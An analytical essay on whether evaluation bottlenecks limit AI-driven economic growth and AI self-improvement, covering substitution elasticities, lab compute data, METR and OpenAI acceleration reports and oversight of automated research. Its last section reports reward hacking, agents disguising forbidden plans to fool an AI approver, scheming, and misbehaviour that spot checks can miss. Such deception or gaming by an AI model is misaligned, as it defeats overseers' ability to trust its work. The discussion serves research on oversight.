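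The estimates depend on which tasks machines had taken over by which year. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to research this, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower limit on the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### The same bottleneck with faster automation

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. They measure the strength of this feedback by

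Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (θ_people + θ_machines × s/(1−s))

Here each θ is the percentage by which people or machines get better at a task when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, and s is the share of income that goes to capital in the long run, about 36 percent. Jones and Tonetti use the return for the whole economy, one third, and set θ for people at 0.5. If machines improve as they have in American business generally, θ for machines is 4.13 and

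Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) ≈ 0.95

If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, it is 9.96, and Φ is about 2.06. Growth is explosive when Φ is above one.

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7 percent | 4 percent |
| Feedback Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
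| Growth in the simulation | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | Nearly 10 percent a year by 2040 |

In the first case, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above the level they would reach at constant growth. In the second, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, unlimited machines on all the others raise output 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 or 20-fold at σ = 0.5. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

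*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to weak links. Weak links explain only part of the gap, because σ is 0.3 in both columns of the table. The columns differ in how fast machines improve, and therefore how fast people hand over their remaining tasks.

In Jones and Tonetti's equations, faster automation makes the ceiling on output rise faster, because when machines take over a task, the people who used to do it can help with the tasks that are left. If σ is 0.3, halving the share of tasks that still need people raises the ceiling 2.7-fold. At the two initial rates in the table, each halving would take about 41 or 17 years. If each took one year, the ceiling would rise 2.7-fold every year with the same σ.

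Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach the optimistic conclusion in a more general model with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

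This contradicts the weak-link models less than it seems to. The six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated, including its evaluation, so it does not describe a laboratory in which AI proposes ideas and people check them. Davidson and colleagues model what happens once software research no longer needs people, whereas Jones and Tonetti show how long growth can take to accelerate while people are still needed.

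The blogger Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar objection to Jones and Tonetti's forecasts. It cites 13 percent growth by 2040 as their fastest scenario and predicts at least 30 percent, mainly because automation will come sooner than they assume. The disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, so estimates of σ from past data would not settle it.

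### Increasing returns and their critics

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth, which they defined as world output rising by 30 percent a year, enough to double it in less than three years. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* covers their central argument, that the economy has increasing returns to scale. With twice as many machines and twice as many AI workers, a country can make twice as much with existing ideas, and the AI workers will also find new ones.

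Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) sets out the numbers behind this argument in order to criticize them. Let α be the percentage by which output rises when every input that money can add, including AI workers, rises by 1 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu take from Bloom and colleagues an estimate that the extra research adds about 0.32 percent more. Growth can then explode if

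α + 0.32 > 1

which requires an α of more than 0.68. Machines and other capital now earn about 42 percent of income in American business, so an α of 0.42 would fall well short. If AI could do everything workers do, α would be 1 and the condition would hold easily.

In a model where AI can do most tasks but not all, α stays the same as machines multiply only if σ is one. If σ is below one, the scarce input matters more and more. In the research formula with σ = 0.5, 1 percent more generation raises output by 0.5 percent at the start, but by only 0.09 percent after generation has grown tenfold. An economy could therefore start with an α above 0.68 and soon drop below it. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument holds only if AI can do every task or σ is at least one.

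The Foundation for American Innovation expects the return to research to fall toward zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. It also argues that increasing returns in one business do not add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria that grows more efficient with every pizza will eventually run out of people who want pizza, and its methods won't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. The Foundation's third objection is that production needs consumers, and even very rich people have only 24 hours a day to consume things.

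The objection about the return to research is the most relevant to takeoff, because the loop cannot accelerate if the return falls far enough. It is also the least certain, since nobody has observed research with millions of AI researchers. The limits on consumption matter more for economic growth than for takeoff, because an AI laboratory with enough money could keep improving its models very quickly even if the wider economy grew slowly.

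### When more knowledge costs more to validate

In the models so far, a shortage of evaluation can slow the growth of knowledge but cannot make knowledge shrink. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, adds a cost that rises with the stock of ideas, and this can reverse growth. With A for the stock and B for all research effort, human and AI, his equation is

dA/dt = B A^φ − κ A^θ

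The first term is the usual knowledge production function. The second is the cost of generating and validating ideas, in which Tritsaris includes peer review, prototypes and regulatory compliance. κ (kappa) sets the size of this cost, and θ sets how steeply it rises as ideas accumulate. In his baseline, φ is 0.5, θ is 2 and κ is 0.1. The following example also uses an invented value of 0.8 for research effort.

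| Stock of ideas | New ideas | Cost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 8.1 | −5.7 |

Knowledge grows until the stock reaches 4 and then stalls. A larger stock would shrink back to 4. In general the stock settles at

A = (B/κ)^(1/(θ−φ))

With the baseline values, the exponent is 2/3, so multiplying research effort by 1,000 raises the final stock only a hundredfold, and growth then stops again. Cutting the cost to a thousandth has the same effect on the final stock.

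This stall occurs whenever θ is greater than φ. If the two are equal, the equation becomes dA/dt = (B − κ)A^φ, and the outcome depends on whether B is greater than κ. Suppose both exponents are 1 and κ is 0.1. Knowledge then grows by 1 percent a year forever if B is 0.11, and shrinks by 1 percent a year if B is 0.09. If B is exactly 0.1, knowledge stays the same. Tritsaris describes growth at this point as constant, but the constant rate is zero.

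Tritsaris writes that knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time if φ is greater than θ, because new ideas then outpace the cost. But this would require φ to be above one, and he limits it to between zero and one. Within that range, knowledge keeps growing when φ exceeds θ but stays finite. His simulations could not have tested φ greater than θ, because they used φ from 0.25 to 1 and θ from 1 to 3, which made a stall nearly certain.

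The equation assumes that the whole stock of ideas must be validated again every year, which is hard to defend. A mathematician who proves a new theorem does not have to check all the old ones again. Validation also takes time and money, but the equation subtracts it from knowledge itself. Repeated validation makes more sense for knowledge that needs maintenance. A change to one software library can break others, and the number of pairs that might conflict grows with the square of the number of libraries, which would give a θ of about 2. Even then, programmers usually test only the libraries that depend on the one they changed.

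A more natural assumption is that each new idea costs more to validate when there are more existing ideas to check it against. The cost then divides the flow of new ideas instead of being subtracted from the stock:

dA/dt = B A^φ / (1 + κ A^θ)

Knowledge now always grows. Once the stock is large, the equation behaves like the standard one with an exponent of φ − θ, or −1.5 with Tritsaris's values. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy implies an exponent of about −2. So the growing difficulty of validation may already be part of the reason ideas seem to get harder to find, but the estimate cannot separate it from the burden of knowledge and everything else that slows research.

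Knowledge can also rise and fall repeatedly. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), a large stock of knowledge can make new ideas so hard to produce that innovation collapses. The stock then declines, innovation becomes easier, and the stock overshoots again. The stock in Tritsaris's model cannot cycle while research effort is fixed, because it always moves straight toward its stalling point. Both results depend on knowledge disappearing when innovation is slow. Skills and equipment decay, but published findings mostly remain available for AI systems to read.

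### What would reveal the elasticity

There seems to be no direct estimate of σ between generation and evaluation. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 0.3 is for capital and labor in the whole economy. It makes a σ below one plausible for research, but we can't use it to distinguish 0.5 from 0.8, and the ceilings at those two values differ by a factor of eight.

Laboratory budgets could help to estimate σ. When the price of generation relative to evaluation changes by some factor, the ratio of spending on generation to spending on evaluation changes by that factor raised to the power 1 − σ. If a laboratory spends equally on both and the relative price of generation falls to a hundredth of its initial level, the laboratory will then spend ten times as much on evaluation as on generation at σ = 0.5, 2.5 times as much at 0.8, and equal amounts at 1. Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the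 income share of computers. But laboratory accounts rarely separate generation from evaluation, since the same scientists and chips do both.

Research output could also be used to estimate σ, but small increases in idea generation would provide little evidence. If generation grows tenfold, output rises to 2.7 times its old level at σ = 0.8 and to 3.2 times at σ = 1, a difference that ordinary errors in measuring research could easily hide. If generation grows a thousandfold, output rises to 8 times its old level at σ = 0.8 and to 32 times at σ = 1, which would be much easier to tell apart.

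National growth figures are even less useful for this purpose. If the Economic Innovation Group is right that ideas spread too slowly between firms, growth could stay low even if evaluation were no obstacle. Scientists' reports of growing backlogs are also weak evidence, because σ depends on how much better the tested ideas become when there are more to choose from.

It also depends on how well laboratories screen candidates, so it may change as AI improves. In the two-stage pipeline, extra candidates added nothing when the laboratory chose at random, but a great deal when it screened them perfectly. A low estimate from laboratories that screen poorly could be out of date within a few years.

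An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give several teams the same testing budget, let some choose from 100 AI-generated candidates and others from 10,000, and count the good ideas each team finds. If the starting weights are equal, as in the formula, the larger pool would roughly double the count at σ = 0.5 and raise it tenfold at σ = 1. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether σ is rising. Machine learning would be a cheap field to start in, because many of its tests need only a computer.

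## Whether evaluation slows AI research on AI

Some machine learning tests need little time or computing power, but others occupy thousands of expensive chips for weeks. These demands matter more for takeoff than those of any other kind of testing, because AI research improves the systems that generate its own ideas. If AI research can speed up without much extra testing, takeoff could be fast even while drug trials stay slow.

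### What it costs to test an idea about AI

An idea in this field might be a better way to filter training data or a change to the design of a neural network. Researchers usually test it first by training two small models, one with the change and one without, to see which does better. A gain in a small model can disappear in a large one, so they also test promising changes in larger training runs. They score the models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers, and someone has to judge what to try next.

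OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how a failure at any step of AI research can hold up the other steps. Researchers have to design an improvement, write evaluations, build software to test the improvement at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and add the successful ideas to a core training run.

The main price of a test is computing power. A common rule of thumb for training a language model is

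arithmetic operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Laboratories usually increase both together, so a model with 100 times as many parameters needs about 10,000 times as much computing power.

Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes one chip 83 hours and costs about $170. Training one with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens costs about $1.7 million. A laboratory that tries 1,000 ideas at the small size and the best ten at the large size spends 99 percent of its money on those ten. As in the earlier example of staged testing, making the first stage more accurate would save far more than making it cheaper.

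### The argument for a software explosion

Some forecasters expect AI to improve itself explosively through better software alone, without any new chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this argument as a model. It starts with an AI system that can do everything a human AI researcher does. The supply of research labor is then

L = H + A K/c

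where H is the number of human researchers, A is the quality of the software, K is the computing power available for running AI, and c sets how much of it each AI researcher needs. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

This larger workforce finds further improvements, according to

dA/dt = θ A^φ F^λ

This is the knowledge production function with research effort F in place of the number of researchers and θ as the constant. If research effort depended on labor alone, progress would accelerate when φ + λ > 1, that is, when the return to research is above one. Whitfill and Wu cite work by Ege Erdil and colleagues that finds this possible, though the evidence is mixed.

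AI may also replace researchers gradually. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, each 1 percent improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. If μ is 0.5, technology has to become four times as good to halve that share.

How fast software improves is uncertain too. The research group Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the measured progress came from better data and from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. Those changes would stop producing extra gains if computing power stopped growing.

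The main objection to the argument is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If better software lets a laboratory run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, each has a tenth as much computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments as one of four possible shortages. The other three are human labor for steps AI can't do, computing power to run the AI researchers, and computing power to train new models.

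In Whitfill and Wu's model, the outcome depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power for experiments. With γ for the weight of computing power in research effort, and a fixed supply of chips, growth is explosive under these conditions:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
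| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

If φ = 0.4, λ = 1 and γ = ½, the left-hand side is 1.4 in the first row, 0.9 in the second and 0.4 in the third, so software improves explosively only if σ is above one. When σ is below one, the fixed supply of chips limits research effort. Growth could then explode only if φ were above one, but in that case a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. Even so, research effort might rise a long way before it reached the limit.

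The supply of chips is not really fixed. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole, partly because much of the world's supply was not yet theirs. Once they have a much larger share, which may happen within a few years, their growth will depend more on how fast the world makes chips. Money is less likely to be the immediate obstacle, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic.

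### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate this σ for leading AI companies. It is close to the elasticity between generation and evaluation, but not identical, because researchers do some of both. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power.

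One version of the model measures computing power by its amount. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of computing power, companies use six times as much computing power per employee, and the ratio of their spending on computing power to their spending on wages triples.

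The other version counts experiments close to the size of a company's largest models. These models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing power got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that extra staff could not replace the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

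| Data | σ with computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. But the estimate in the last row, 0.89, is below one, which under their conditions would rule out an explosion unless φ were above one. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be one or slightly more.

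The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends on how staff numbers changed. They warn that it could be badly wrong. They also note that the first version's estimate changed enormously when they controlled for training computing, although it should not have changed at all.

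### Making experiments go further

Researchers can run fewer tests if they spend more labor choosing them. By thinking longer about an idea, they may find its flaw without testing it, or design one experiment that answers three questions. This is a reason to expect σ to be above zero. How much labor can replace testing depends on how well anyone can judge an untested idea, which the expert reviewers in Si and colleagues' study of language research could barely do.

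Smaller experiments also save computing power. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a number x. If researchers can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the laboratory can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. However, a fixed x does not change the conditions for an explosion, because it raises the ceiling only once. To keep the ceiling rising, AI would have to keep improving at predicting large runs from small ones.

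Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes a "Science of Scaling" team at Anthropic that tries to reduce uncertainty before the company commits computing power to large runs. Changes that help larger models more are the hardest for such a team to spot. Suppose one change improves efficiency by 5 percent at every size, while another makes a small model 2 percent worse and a large one 30 percent better. A laboratory that tested only small models would keep the first and discard the second. Testing at several sizes could reveal the trend, but the larger tests would again make up most of the cost.

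Laboratories can also test ideas on models that are cheaper to train, and better software could make last year's best model cheap enough to use this way. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because laboratories also use the better software to improve the frontier model. Shifting money from training to research would help for a while. A company that moved from Whitfill and Wu's one-to-three split between research and training to an even split could run three times as many near-frontier experiments, but it would have a third less computing power for its largest models.

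OpenAI's experience suggests that a shortage of chips was delaying experiments. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful attempts) on these models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers used more computing power on other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" for progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

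### What OpenAI's agents can do unaided

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, estimated that in October agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

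The saving depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a person checks every result reliably and redoes the failures. Delegation then saves human time only if

checking time < success rate × time to do the task

For it to be worthwhile to delegate a three-hour task to an agent, checking the result had to take less than 41 minutes in March. By October it could take up to 83 minutes. More capable agents therefore make delegation worthwhile even for work that is fairly slow to check. But at a 46 percent success rate, more than half of the results are failures, and someone or something still has to find them.

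Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents have a 79 percent success rate for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for complex code that serves models to users. Monitoring a run is part of testing, so AI can help to evaluate things as well as produce them. But noticing that a run has crashed or gone off course is much easier than deciding whether a successful small run justifies a large one.

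People still make most of those decisions. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote, and that people judged which ideas and results to pursue. The researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

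The measurements also leave out some of the tasks that are hardest to evaluate. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI system classify whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so the record doesn't show that testing has stopped being a limit.

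### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, looked at results instead of tasks. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

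Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence that a shortage of evaluation has not yet stopped AI research from speeding up, but it is hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

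It also doesn't show that ideas can replace tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a formula in which

software progress = labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling labor alone raises the rate of progress by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate. After allowing for extra research computing, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection is about the computing power used for experiments.

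The formula also shows why research speeds up less than researchers do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a claim that one of Anthropic's models had quadrupled the productivity of the company's employees. One strict interpretation is that AI helped as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. Even if it were true, software progress would be only about 2.1 times as fast, because computing power would stay fixed.

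A change in training, rather than AI researchers, could also explain why the pace of Anthropic's models doubled in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. If each company sped up only once, Anthropic may have just adopted large-scale reasoning training later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough at the time.

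### The fall in pretraining loss

Benchmark results depend on which tasks the designers choose. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes a simpler measure, the loss in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. He published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and note the probability p it assigns to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text,

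loss = average of −ln p

A lower loss means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

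This rules out the idea that pretraining at OpenAI has run out of improvements. The chart doesn't show how much testing the improvements needed, because it leaves out how much computing power each model used, and more chips, better ideas and better selection of ideas would all lower the loss. The two straight lines don't show a feedback loop either. If each improvement sped up the next, the second line would keep getting steeper, and less than a year of data is too little to tell whether it is.

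In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of computing power available. The interviews with OpenAI's researchers fit this account fairly well, since the researchers credited AI with important pretraining ideas only for GPT-6.2 Astra, well after the loss began to fall faster. If gw is right, ideas accumulated because the company could not run a successful large test, so evaluation was the bottleneck before 2026 and part of the acceleration came from clearing the backlog.

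Some of the change could also be measurement error. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. The article's author doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

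Pachocki thinks pretraining could see a rapid series of advances, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. A computer can score the results in both fields, but measuring an idea's effect on loss requires training a model. Pretraining could therefore advance as fast as mathematics only if small training runs predicted the results of large ones well, or if computing power for experiments grew very quickly.

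### Progress that benchmarks do not capture

Loss leaves out much of what makes models useful. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, mostly through training after pretraining.

The opposite gap appeared in 2026, when loss started falling much faster but two indices that combine many benchmark results stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that gains less from reasoning at length could predict text much better without improving as much on benchmarks.

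Feedback that is easy to get may explain some of the progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI found that an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived, although other measures did. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The difference may be because recent training has focused on settings where models can try things and correct their mistakes. If so, models may improve more slowly at research where each attempt requires a large training run.

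Real research tasks also seem harder than benchmark scores imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time on benchmarks with the length in companies' internal data. The benchmark length was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The comparison mixes different tasks and ways of judging success, so the exact ratios matter less than the fact that the gap is large.

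Building better benchmarks is becoming difficult too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. One likely reason is that the tasks are longer. Evaluators would have to pay for more than eight years of skilled work to time people on 100 month-long tasks, with one person per task. By the time they finished, laboratories might have newer models that needed harder tasks.

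## Oversight of research done by AI

Oversight is harder than the rest of evaluation because an AI system, unlike a battery material, may adapt to the tests used to judge it. Developers train AI systems on the results of such tests, and a system may even mislead the people who run them. A harder benchmark can show what a system is able to do, but people who want to rely on its research also need to know whether it did the work honestly. A high score is weak evidence of that if the system has learned to get high scores.

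### Honest errors, exploited measures and deception

A system makes an honest error when it tries to do a task and gets it wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system doing research builds a test for deceptive behavior and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The file name could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Human researchers would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

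Developers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weak model's judgments. One task was to tell right answers to math problems from wrong ones. The agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak model.

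In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose 1,601 training methods, each of which needed approval from a second AI system. In eight cases, a later review concluded that the agent had tried to pass off a forbidden plan as an allowed one. This attempted deception was aimed only at getting a better score. Researchers worry more about scheming, in which a system secretly pursues a goal of its own.

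Each failure needs a different kind of check. Repeating the work independently can catch many honest errors. Testing a result on new data can expose an exploit. However, some of the shortcuts that Wen and colleagues found also worked on the harder problems they had set aside for testing, so they recommend using entirely new datasets.

Deception is harder to catch because the system may have prepared for the check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) compares the person checking the work to a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. Those qualities are good evidence only if the suspect could not have invented such a story. Carlsmith therefore wants people to check how a system produces its work as well as the work itself. They can study its behavior in many situations, or look inside it for signs of its goals.

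Training can make errors harder to find even if the system is not trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a system makes 50 errors that are easy to spot and 50 that are hard. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, or 50 in total. Training then removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, which leaves five easy ones and 45 hard ones. Reviewers now find nine errors instead of 50, which looks like an 82 percent improvement. But the system still makes 50 errors, half as many as before, and reviewers now catch only 18 percent of them.

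### What spot checks can support

If people cannot check everything, they can check a random sample. Let f be the share of outputs that are flawed, d the share of flaws that the checker catches, and n the number of outputs checked. Then

chance of finding no flaws = (1 − f × d)^n

If 1 percent of outputs are flawed and the checker catches every flaw, 300 checks have a 4.9 percent chance of finding none. So 300 clean checks support, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that under 1 percent of outputs are flawed. If the checker misses some flaws, the same confidence requires a larger sample.

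| Share of flaws the checker catches | Clean checks needed to support "under 1 percent flawed" |
|---|---|
| All | About 300 |
| Half | About 600 |
| 18 percent | About 1,700 |
| None | No number is enough |

At two hours each, 300 checks would take one person 15 weeks. Supporting a claim of under 0.1 percent would take ten times as long. The results apply only to the system that produced the sample, so a new model needs new checks.

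Usually nobody knows how many flaws the checker misses. A laboratory can estimate the number by planting errors, as Bianchi and colleagues did with scientific papers, but planted errors may be easier to find than the ones that remain after training.

A low overall rate of flaws is also not enough if the flaws are in the outputs that matter most. Suppose agents produce 10,000 results, and ten of these determine whether a company approves its next model. A random sample of 300 has only a 26 percent chance of including any of the ten. If one of the ten is wrong, the sample has a 97 percent chance of missing it, and the claim that under 1 percent of results are flawed could still be true.

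The company should instead check all ten results thoroughly. It would need to know which results matter, and that may be difficult when thousands of small findings feed into one decision. A clean record on routine work would also be misleading if the system misbehaved only when the stakes were high.

### The worry about automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Carlsmith thinks people may have to automate much of it, because human researchers are too few and too slow to keep up if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which people and the current model gather evidence on whether the next model is safe. If the next model seems safe, it helps assess its own successor, and so on. If each assessment had a 5 percent chance of approving an unsafe model, the chance of at least one mistake in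 ten generations would be about 40 percent.

The argument against this plan is that developers will approve unsafe systems. It has three premises: AI will produce most alignment research, faster than people can check it; many claims in that research will have no quick, decisive test; and the AI's errors may favor the system that made them.

AI can already produce alignment research faster than people can check it by hand. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say their agents proposed far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Automatic tests ranked the methods, so people didn't have to inspect them all. Each agent also had to write a short paper explaining its method before training began, and could not change it after seeing the results. Wen and colleagues report spending far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them.

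AI can also help people judge research, for example by breaking a question into easier parts or by having two systems argue opposite sides. Carlsmith doubts that these techniques would let a crowd of untrained workers judge new work in string theory. He is more hopeful about using them to judge alignment research at the level of top human experts, which is all his plan needs at first. Poor record-keeping is a more immediate obstacle. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run.

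Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge them. In some research, people try to improve a number, such as how often a model resists flattering its users. In ordinary science, experiments and mathematics gradually expose wrong ideas. Conceptual research has no such number and no decisive tests, so people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, as they do in philosophy, and they often continue to disagree.

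Carlsmith objects that a lot of alignment research is ordinary science. AI could do a great deal of it, including research on how to judge conceptual work. For example, developers could leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. A method that worked there might also help people judge alignment research they could not evaluate alone.

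Recent experiments show that AI can do well when success is easy to measure. Wen and colleagues scored their agents by how much of a performance gap a method closed:

score = (trained model − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a trained model that is right 70 percent of the time scores 0.5. On a task about which chatbot replies people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

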